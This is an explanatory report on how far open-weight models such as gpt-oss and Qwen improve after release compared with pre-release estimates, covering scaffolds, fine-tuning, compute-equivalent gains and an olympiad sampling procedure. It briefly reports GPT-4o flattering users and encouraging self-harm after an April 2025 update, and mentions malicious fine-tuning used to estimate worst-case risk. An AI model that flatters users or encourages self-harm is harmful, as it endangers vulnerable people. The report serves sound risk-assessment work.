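# How much open-weight AI models improve after release, compared with estimates made before release

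## What is being compared when a released model is said to have improved?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users can then run the model on their own hardware. They can also train it further, connect it to a web browser or give it more time on each problem, and any of these changes may raise its scores above those its developer published at release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, uses "capability overhang" for improvements after release that go beyond what the first safety evaluations showed.

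The size of that overhang matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because the decision relies on tests done beforehand and can't be undone. The size is also easy to misstate. "The model improved by 20 points" may mean 20 points over a quick first test or over the best result its developer could get. "The model" may also refer to the released weights, a variant somebody made from them, or a largely different successor with the same name.

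### How developers build and test a model

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights until it predicts that text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which encodes broad knowledge but has had little training in following instructions.

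Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce its own answers and reward the good ones. Software can often check the answers in mathematics and programming. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Some papers, including *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), use "post-training" only for work done before release. The wider sense also includes training that other people do after release.

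A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for combining several attempts. It can change results a great deal without altering the model's weights. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five closed models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web searches and file reading. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder tasks was 14 percentage points, or 28 after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

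*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls all such techniques post-training enhancements. It sorts them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, it proposes the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so it is affordable for many people who could never have trained the model.

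A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get the model's best performance on those tasks. A tester who makes little effort will record failures caused by a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a refusal, and a better score later may mean only that somebody fixed these problems. Starace cites an example from Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation.

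### Why nobody can take the weights back

A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can change it quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which at the time of writing had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

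Hosting sites can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual users. Deletion does little to stop someone who has kept a copy or knows someone who has. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flawed behaviour has good reason to keep using the old files.

People discard fine-tunes that turn out worse and keep the ones that turn out better, so the best result from a given set of weights can only rise with time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks developers to consider a distribution of possible variants. It recommends assessing the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights, which may be well above what the model shows as released.

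The comparison also needs a clear starting date, because some developers now open access in steps. Tse and colleagues report that the Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. For an open-weight model, the relevant date is when the full weights are published. Until then, the developer can still change the model or decide not to release the weights, so anything learned in the earlier steps belongs to the estimate made before release.

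### Default score, elicited score, upper bound

A pre-release estimate is whatever a developer measured or predicted about a model before publishing its weights. The most common kind is the default score, which is the model's result as shipped, with standard instructions and settings. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases its headline results on one attempt per problem, using the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

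Even a default score is of little use as a baseline unless the settings are reported with it. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort and run it with or without tools. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort without tools and 97.9% at high effort with them. Someone who recorded the first number as the release score and saw the second a year later would report a gain of 47.5 points, although OpenAI had published both in the same table when it released the model.

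A developer gets an elicited score by trying to bring out the model's best performance, with good tools, a scaffold suited to the test, many attempts, or fine-tuning aimed at the skill being tested. The best-documented case is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which trained the model towards harmful capability before release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

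An upper bound is a claim that nobody will get more than a certain level of performance out of the weights, perhaps within a stated time or budget. It may be a number, or a statement that the model will stay below some danger threshold. It is easily confused with an elicited score. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, and that simulated attacks which modify the weights provide "tighter upper bounds". Strictly speaking, a simulated attack also gives only a lower bound. If a developer fine-tunes a model to 45%, somebody with better data or a method invented next year may reach more. The 45% is an upper bound only if no outsider will do better than the developer did. That assumption may be reasonable for a company with strong in-house methods and a large budget, but it is a forecast that the measurement alone can't establish.

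Suppose a developer tests a model on a benchmark before release. The model scores 30% by default and 45% after the developer's best elicitation, and the developer predicts that nobody will get it above 55%. A year later, someone gets 60% from the same weights. The forecast error is the later result minus the estimate, so it depends on which estimate is used.

| Pre-release estimate | Figure before release | Result a year later | Forecast error |
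|---|---|---|---|
| Default score | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Score after best elicitation | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Stated upper bound | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The largest difference in the last column, 30 points, is the least damaging to the developer, who had already found 15 of those points and never offered the default score as a prediction. Only the 5 points above the bound contradict the developer's prediction. If a decision to publish relied on the bound, those 5 points call that decision into question.

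If the later result had been 50%, the differences would have been 20, 5 and minus 5 points. The minus 5 would not be an error, because an upper bound is supposed to lie above the result. Unlike the other estimates, a bound should be judged on both whether it held and how tight it was, because a developer who sets every bound at 99% will almost never be wrong but will give readers no useful information.

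A post-release gain is a separate quantity, equal to what the weights, or models made from them, later achieve minus what somebody measured at release. In the example, it is 30 points over the default score or 15 over the elicited one. This gain doesn't depend on whether anyone made a forecast. A forecast can be very good even when the gain over the default score is large, if the developer expected the gain and said so.

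### Which improvements belong to the released model

The hypothetical model's score could have risen from 30% to 60% because somebody wrote a better scaffold, found a better prompt or used more computation per question. In that case, the weights are still the files the developer published, so the gain clearly belongs to the released model.

Or somebody may have trained the weights further. Linåker and colleagues describe how users take a base model, fine-tune it, compress it or use it in distillation, and upload the result as a derivative model. Gains in such derivatives count too, because they show what other people could make from the published weights. A later fine-tune counts whether the original developer or a hobbyist made it, provided it starts from weights that were already public.

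A new model in the same family does not count as an improvement to the released one. Alibaba's Qwen3 outscores its Qwen2.5, but Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 from scratch, so the comparison measures Alibaba's progress between the two releases and does not show what an existing copy of Qwen2.5 can do. Charts of "open model progress" often join successive releases in a single line, and the slope of that line does not measure post-release gain.

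Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If somebody fine-tunes an old open-weight model on answers written by a newer and better model, the gain is credited to the old model, not to the newer one, because training started from the old model's weights. Part of the new skill comes from the newer model, which may not have existed when the old one was released. This makes such gains hard to predict, but a developer who wants to know how much a model could improve after release still has to account for them.

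Even with a clear rule, choosing a baseline and tracing a model's ancestry remain difficult in practice. Developers often publish a base model together with a version they have post-trained themselves, and an outsider's fine-tune will look far more impressive when compared with the base model. Since anyone could download the developer's tuned version on the first day, the fair comparison is with the better of the two. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone that one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing these relationships across a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods, and tracing models that blend several parents remains an unsolved problem. Anyone compiling gains from derivatives therefore has to rely heavily on what uploaders say about their own models.

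Users' attention is also uneven. Linåker and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of Hugging Face, report that 1% of the models there account for 99% of downloads, and that developers gather around a model when it appears and soon move on to newer ones. The evidence is therefore concentrated on a few popular model families in their first months after release. Other models may well have no recorded gains because nobody tried to improve them.

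### Most developers published default scores only

Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a foundation model in 2025. They read the technical documents for each one's most downloaded model family, looking for safety measures specific to open weights. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had described tests of how the model behaves after somebody modifies it. The documents for the other nine, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5, did not mention such tests. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without publishing them, but nobody can score an unpublished estimate. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published results of adversarial fine-tuning from before release,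 though a statement kept from an earlier version is weaker evidence than a new search.

For most open-weight models, the only pre-release figures are default scores, some of them measured at generous settings. Comparing these with later results in effect tests a forecast that the model will never do better than it did on release day. Hardly any developer has made that forecast, and few would defend it. It is still worth testing, because any decision to release a model based on its release scores alone implicitly assumes it. But a large gap between the release scores and later results shows that the scores were a poor guide to the future, not that anyone predicted badly.

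When the forecast of no change is wrong, it is also almost always too low. Apart from noise and corrections to faulty tests, the best result so far cannot fall, so further attempts at improvement can only match or raise it. It is therefore unsurprising that open-weight models improve after release. It is more useful to know how much they improve, on which tasks, and whether the few developers who did more than report a default score made more accurate estimates.

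## How can different gains be put on one scale?

Suppose one fine-tune takes a model from 20% to 70% on a set of programming problems, and another takes a different model from 90% to 95% on a mathematics exam. The first gain is ten times as large in percentage points, but the second fine-tune removed half of the model's remaining mistakes and could not have added more than 10 points. Comparing gains across many tests requires a scale that adjusts for the starting score and, ideally, for how hard each test is to improve on. Log-odds adjust for the starting score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is meant to adjust for both, but it requires much stronger assumptions.

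### Log-odds

A gain can be measured as the change in a model's log-odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 20% gives odds of 0.25 and a score of 70% gives odds of 2.33. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance of success. A rise from 20% to 70% is a gain of 0.85 − (−1.39), or about 2.2, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 2.94 − 2.20, or about 0.75. The first gain is about three times the second on this scale.

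| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 70% | 50 | 2.23 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 |

The log-odds scale has a basis in test theory. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, uses the Rasch model, which gives the chance that a model completes a task as 1/(1 + e^(β−θ)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The log-odds of success therefore equal θ − β, so when ability rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on every task. Because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, the log-odds of its average score follow ability only roughly, but near 0% and 100% they follow it better than percentage points do.

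The log-odds scale becomes too sensitive near 0% and 100%. In the last row of the table, a rise from 1% to 2% counts almost as much as a rise from 90% to 95%, even though going from 1% to 2% on a test of 100 questions takes just one more correct answer. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) rescales accuracy before fitting any curve, so that guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. After rescaling, it becomes a rise from about 7% to 20%, a gain of 1.25. Flawed questions can also lower the highest achievable score, so a perfect model might get only 95%.

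One unit of log-odds also means different things on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale. In their formula, the log-odds of a score equal the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope specific to that benchmark. When a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small improvement in the model changes the score a lot. When difficulty varies widely, the same improvement barely changes the score. Comparing log-odds gains on two benchmarks is therefore safe only if their slopes are similar or have been estimated.

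Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It would be useful for scoring fine-tunes, but Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would exclude many uploaded fine-tunes. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software-engineering version. Fine-tunes tend to be more uneven in ability than general-purpose models because people usually make them for one kind of task.

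### Compute-equivalent gain

Log-odds can be worked out from any two scores. They don't show whether a gain would have been cheap or expensive to get by simply training a bigger model. Davidson and colleagues measure exactly that, using training compute (the amount of arithmetic that goes into training) as the common currency. Their definition has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
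2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The ratio C′/C is the CEG.

A CEG of 1 means no gain. The definition assumes that all training is compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute could have given the same performance.

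Step 3 is the main difficulty. Usually nobody has trained the larger model, so the estimate comes from a curve fitted to the scores of existing models and depends largely on the curve's slope. If an enhancement adds 7 points to a benchmark score and tenfold compute adds 10, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5. If tenfold compute adds only 5 points, the same enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(7/5), or about 25, so halving the slope squares the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

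Scores rise with compute at different rates on different benchmarks, so the same gain in points can give different CEGs. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute adds around 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and around 17 on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. A 7-point gain would then have a CEG of 3.8 on the first and 2.6 on the second. The 12-point slope holds only for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations. Below that, most models score no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, so extra compute barely raises their scores and nearly any working enhancement would have an enormous CEG.

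A straight line fitted to scores must also fail eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that benchmark accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. This allows log-odds gains to be converted to CEGs. If tenfold compute adds b to the log-odds, an enhancement that adds g has a CEG of 10^(g/b). If b is 1, the rise from 90% to 95% would be equivalent to using about 5.6 times the compute, and the rise from 20% to 70% to using about 170 times. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) calculates CEGs from a fitted S-curve of this kind and estimates a CEG of roughly 10 for early reasoning training.

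That work also shows why CEG is of limited use for the models that matter most here. Epoch AI could not fit a good curve for Qwen or DeepSeek, because too few models in those families had usable data. The right comparison was also unclear, because DeepSeek had partly distilled V3, the intended baseline for its reasoning model R1, from an earlier version of R1. For most fine-tunes of open-weight models, log-odds are therefore the better scale in practice, because a reader can calculate them from published scores without guessing training budgets.

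The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between models with fast-growing and slow-growing compute eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score, but never closes on some measures without one, such as the number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on). A model whose reliability on each step improves from 98% to 99.5% gains only 1.5 points, but its chance of finishing a job of 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed, rises from 36% to 78%.

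Improvements near the top can also take a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues consider an idealised model in which an answer is right only if every word fragment in it is right, and each fragment has the same independent chance of error. Using a standard estimate of how errors fall as training grows, they find that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. Going from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, so on that calculation it is a much bigger improvement than a 5-point difference makes it look, though the assumption of independent errors is strong.

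### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues calculated CEGs from published results on post-training enhancements in all five of their categories. In the tools category, Toolformer trained a small model to call a calculator, a search engine and other aids. The prompting category includes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model how to reason step by step. The scaffolding category includes Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), in which a model tries several actions, reflects on its failures and explores the promising branches further. For choosing among solutions, they examined the methods DeepMind's AlphaCode used to pick a few programs to submit out of thousands. The data category includes fine-tuning on cleaned-up scientific text, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training a model on human demonstrations and preferences.

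Their table has 16 entries, and 14 of them received a CEG, most of them above 5. These six show the range:

| Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as share of pretraining compute | Cost per answer, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | up to 10 |
| LATS agent | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
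| AlphaCode selection | about 6 on a programming test | about 0.45% | under 2 |
| Data cleaning | about 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on instruction following | 0.31% | 1 |

The cost columns have held up better than the gains because they rest mostly on simple counts. For example, fine-tuning Toolformer took about 10^19 operations, while pretraining its base model took 1.5 × 10^22. Even the most compute-intensive fine-tuning in the table, on cleaned scientific text, took about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Enhancements that need no training often use more compute on every question instead. One method in the survey generates 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and has a second model grade them, which multiplies the cost per answer by about 200. That is still very little money for somebody who wants to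 show that a model can do a task once, but it may rule the method out for a company serving millions of users.

These compute figures leave out labour. In one project, people labelled 800,000 individual reasoning steps so that a model could learn to judge them. The project used roughly 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, but the labelling would have taken more than a thousand hours even at five seconds a label.

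The gains describe older models. Most come from closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and several of the baselines had no instruction training. Developers now do that training before release, so the 3,900 figure can't be added to a current model's release score. The newsletter writer Henry Josephson was already calling the survey's estimates "potentially dated" in May 2025.

An experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, shows how much the measured gain depends on this choice of baseline. METR gave 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning to agents built on successive versions of GPT-4. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained version completed 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 completed 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better tools, better prompts and a trained model that picked the best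 of eight possible actions at every step. Together these raised the score to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. In log-odds, OpenAI's post-training added about 2.1 and METR's improvements added about 0.36.

METR says both numbers could be off. It spent only a day or two on prompting the raw version, which exaggerates OpenAI's share, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, which may have reduced METR's share. Someone with open weights would not face that restriction. Still, the gap between 2.1 and 0.36 is a good reason not to apply CEGs measured on raw models to models that a competent developer has already tuned.

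Scaffolds have changed since 2023 too. The figure for LATS compares an elaborate agent with a plain prompt. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two companies' specialised coding scaffolds with METR's ordinary ones and found little difference in the length of task that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could complete. A better scaffold adds less when the baseline already includes a reasonable one.

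### Why so many entries begin with "over"

Davidson and colleagues ran no models themselves, so they could rarely carry out step 3 of their definition. Instead, they looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a large model without it. In those cases, the large model's compute was not enough to match the enhancement, so the ratio of the large model's compute to the small model's is a lower bound on the CEG.

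Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain is listed as "over 20", though the true value could be 25 or 500. The bound for chain of thought comes from comparing PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, a ratio of about 9. Google had not trained a larger PaLM, so this comparison could not have given a bound above 9, however well the prompting worked. The size of a bound therefore depends partly on which models a company happened to train.

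The survey's figures can't be assumed to be too low, because each bound depends on the pair of models compared, and several pairs make the enhancement look better than it is. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its training compute implies and easier to beat. Where a benchmark offered several valid pairs, Davidson and colleagues kept the one with the highest CEG. In two cases the models came from different families. One case involved Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, whose training compute was unknown. Davidson and colleagues judged that ChatGPT had used between 4 and 24 times as much as Orca, and took the geometric midpoint, about 10, as the CEG. Orca is the entry closest to a post-release gain for published weights,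 but its CEG is largely a guess about ChatGPT's training compute.

The best evidence of how much an entry can change is in the survey's appendix, where Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain of thought again, using models from Anthropic that were probably better balanced than PaLM. On seven of eight datasets, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2.0, compared with "over 9" in the main table. They attribute the difference to the new datasets containing less mathematics and symbol manipulation, and to the larger comparison model being less undertrained. On the eighth dataset, of algebra problems, the method produced a CEG of 0.05, which would make the prompting equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. Chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but without it the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped downward.

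Some of the point estimates are no more reliable. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. To convert that gain into compute, Davidson and colleagues had only two models to compare, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by 15 points and by an estimated factor of ten in compute. This gives 10^(39/15), or about 400, which they call very uncertain. The 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two separate bounds, 30 for training on demonstrations and 130 for training on preferences, but a footnote to the same figure multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. Both results are based on how often human raters preferred the answers, which is what the training was designed to maximise.

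### A high CEG on one test is not a stronger model

Training with more compute tends to improve a model at many things together, but most enhancements help only with some tasks. A CEG measured on one task therefore may not carry over to others. Toolformer's CEG was over 20 on arithmetic and about 7 or more on general question answering, but it gained almost nothing in translation even though one of its tools was a translator. Adding a searchable store of text to a language model gave a CEG of 43 for predicting Wikipedia articles, between 8 and 17 on general web text, and close to 1 on two other tests. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

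Researchers who invent a technique also choose which tests to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models if their technique does better. Both habits raise the published CEGs. So does using a test on which scaling barely helps, as the GPQA Diamond example showed. For some tasks the ratio is meaningless. A language model without a scaffold can't run a chemistry robot, however much pretraining it gets, so a scaffold that makes this possible has no finite CEG. The survey therefore gives no CEG for several agents, and its figures can omit a very useful enhancement.

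The same technique can also have a different CEG on a larger model. Chain of thought usually helps bigger models more, and the survey measured each technique only at the model size its inventors had used. For changes to pretraining, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it could account for came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Anson Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI reports one of the paper's comparisons, in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When efficiency depends on scale, the result also depends on the direction of the calculation, because the extra compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced one no longer equals the compute the enhancement saves at a given score.

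### How gains combine

People who download a model usually combine several improvements, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and repeated attempts. If enhancements worked independently, their CEGs would multiply, and Toolformer, chain of thought and AlphaCode's selection methods would together be equivalent to using over 1,000 times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues think this is unlikely and expect diminishing returns. Two techniques often fix the same mistakes, so the second adds less than it would alone.

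Their data could not settle the matter, because few papers reported each technique both alone and in combination. The closest case is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text. Google tested it with and without majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the estimated CEG from 5 to 6. On a much harder set, the estimate rose from 1,700 to 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that their curve was no longer reliable. The survey had no figures for voting without the fine-tuning, so even this case doesn't show how much the two techniques' gains overlap.

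Controlled experiments can measure combinations of improvements directly. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes one in which Josephson's team trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without several known improvements to pretraining. Three of them together had a CEG of about 3.5. The team measured how well the model predicted text but did not test it on tasks or study anything done after pretraining.

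A more relevant result comes from *Thomson* (2026), which describes further post-training of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The developers also tested a method called Fusion, which uses about four times the computation on each question. On an average of four groups of benchmarks, the results were:

| | Without Fusion | With Fusion | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B as released | 65.1% | 71.2% | 6.1 | 0.28 |
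| After further post-training | 71.9% | 73.9% | 2.0 | 0.10 |

Further post-training added 6.8 points and Fusion added 6.1, which sum to 12.9. Together they added only 8.8, so the sum is almost 50% larger than the true gain. Fusion's gain in log-odds also fell, from 0.28 to 0.10, once the weights were better, which shows that the shortfall isn't just an effect of scores getting closer to 100%. This is one model and one pair of techniques, but adding up gains from separate papers risks the same error.

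Soon after the survey appeared, Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, tried to extend it into a forecast of how quickly enhancements improve. Their paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, gives only very rough rates and concludes that the existing data are insufficient. It recommends experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an average CEG.

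## How much do scaffolds, tools and extra inference add to unchanged weights?

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA reported a gold-medal score with it on that summer's informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils. Without training the model further, they had it write thousands of programs for each part of every problem and developed a procedure called GenCluster to choose which ones to submit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) includes intermediate results that show how much of the improvement came from writing more programs and how much from choosing well among them.

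### From 5,000 programs to 50 submissions

The contest had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score on each subtask is the best that any of their submissions achieved. According to the International Olympiad in Informatics, a gold medal in 2025 took at least 438.30 of the 600 points.

GenCluster handles each subtask in four steps:

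1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs independently of one another. Software discards any that don't compile.
2. The model writes 100 generators of random test inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. An input passes if at least 75% of the validators accept it. Software runs every program on 100 such inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in one cluster. Nobody knows the correct outputs at this stage, so the clusters show only which programs behave alike.
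3. The clusters play a tournament. The program with the longest written reasoning represents its cluster, and the model reads two representatives at a time and picks the better one. Each cluster plays ten matches against random opponents, and its wins decide its rank.
4. Software submits programs from the clusters in order of rank, one per cluster, starting with the last and usually hardest subtask. It moves to the next subtask once a program gets full marks.

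Samadi and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask, and with GenCluster on a much smaller pool:

| Programs per subtask | Rule for choosing submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Random | 300 |
| 5,000 | Longest reasoning | 277 |
| 5,000 | Largest clusters | 300 |
| 5,000 | Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| 5,000 | GenCluster | 447 |
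| 50 | GenCluster | 332 |

Choosing at random from 5,000 programs is on average no better than writing only as many programs as the rules let you submit. The 300 points are therefore roughly what gpt-oss-120b gets from 50 submissions per problem with no selection. GenCluster added 147 points by sorting the same pool. With only 50 programs per subtask to sort, it reached 332, so most of its advantage also depended on a large pool.

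The gold medal is less certain than the gain, because the score of 447 comes from a single run and is only about 8 points above the gold threshold. A repeat run could well have earned silver.

If we treat the share of points as a success rate, the rise from 300 to 447 is a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b earned 40.7% of the points, or about 244, with one attempt in a slightly different set-up. Measured from that score, the gain is about 1.4. NVIDIA measured both baselines itself after the release, so these are post-release gains and do not test any prediction by OpenAI.

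The procedure used about 7.3 billion tokens (word fragments) to write the programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, the contest would cost about $7,300, or $1,200 per problem. For each subtask, the model did roughly as much work as 10,000 single attempts would take, about 50 times as much as in the generate-and-grade method in the 2023 survey.

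### Why the other open models gained less

Before running the full procedure, Samadi and colleagues compared four open-weight models by their best score over all the programs each model wrote, with no limit on submissions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B did better than gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 when each wrote few programs, but it gained less as the number grew. Both gpt-oss models gained more than the other two, and only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask.

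The most likely explanation in the paper is the length of reasoning. The gpt-oss models kept improving as the limit on each answer rose to 120,000 tokens, while Qwen3 stopped improving at about 48,000. DeepSeek-R1 was still improving at 64,000, the most it could handle. With shorter limits, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the gpt-oss models. Long reasoning may give a model a small chance of solving a hard subtask, and thousands of attempts can then produce a solution. Samadi and colleagues did not test this explanation separately from other differences between the models.

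The full GenCluster procedure was run only on gpt-oss-120b, which was chosen because it responded best to extra samples. The 147-point gain is therefore a poor guide to what GenCluster would add to a typical open model.

### A correct answer must appear, and something must recognise it

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% with 50 attempts and more than 99% with 5,000. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

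In the 0.1% case, 5,000 attempts produce about five correct programs, so submitting 50 attempts at random gives only a 5% chance of including a correct one. Majority voting doesn't help much, because it works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. That is often the case in school mathematics but seldom in olympiad programming, which would explain why voting scored only 14 points more than random choice.

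GenCluster relies on the model being better at comparing two programs than at writing a correct one. The model's comparisons were good but far from perfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters, but all the subtasks of a problem share the same 50 submissions, so a program ranked 40th may never be submitted. The gap between GenCluster's score and the best possible score from the same pool widened as the pool grew, because the model was producing correct programs faster than the procedure could find them.

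Selection is much easier with a better source of feedback. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues replaced GenCluster with GenCorrect, which uses the contest's own grader. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and software submits ten that differ from one another. The model sees their subtask scores and some of the earlier programs before writing the next 200. Five rounds reach the 50-submission limit with at most 1,000 programs per problem, whereas GenCluster needed more than 30,000 on average.

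The team tested GenCorrect on two NVIDIA models that it had already fine-tuned for programming contests. With the weights held fixed, the smaller model rose from 291 points on one attempt to 468 after five rounds, and the larger from 304 to 502. The gains in log-odds are about 1.3 and 1.6. Some of this may not carry over to other models, because the fine-tuning data included examples of improving an earlier program, which is what models do under GenCorrect. The gap between the two models grew from 13 points to 34, so their single-attempt scores were a poor guide to how differently they would respond to more computation.

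Feedback helped less when it contained less information. On the 2025 finals of a university contest in which a program either passes or fails, repeated rounds raised the smaller model's score from 8.6 to 9.4 problems out of 12 and the larger model's from 9.0 to 9.6. Both soon stopped improving.

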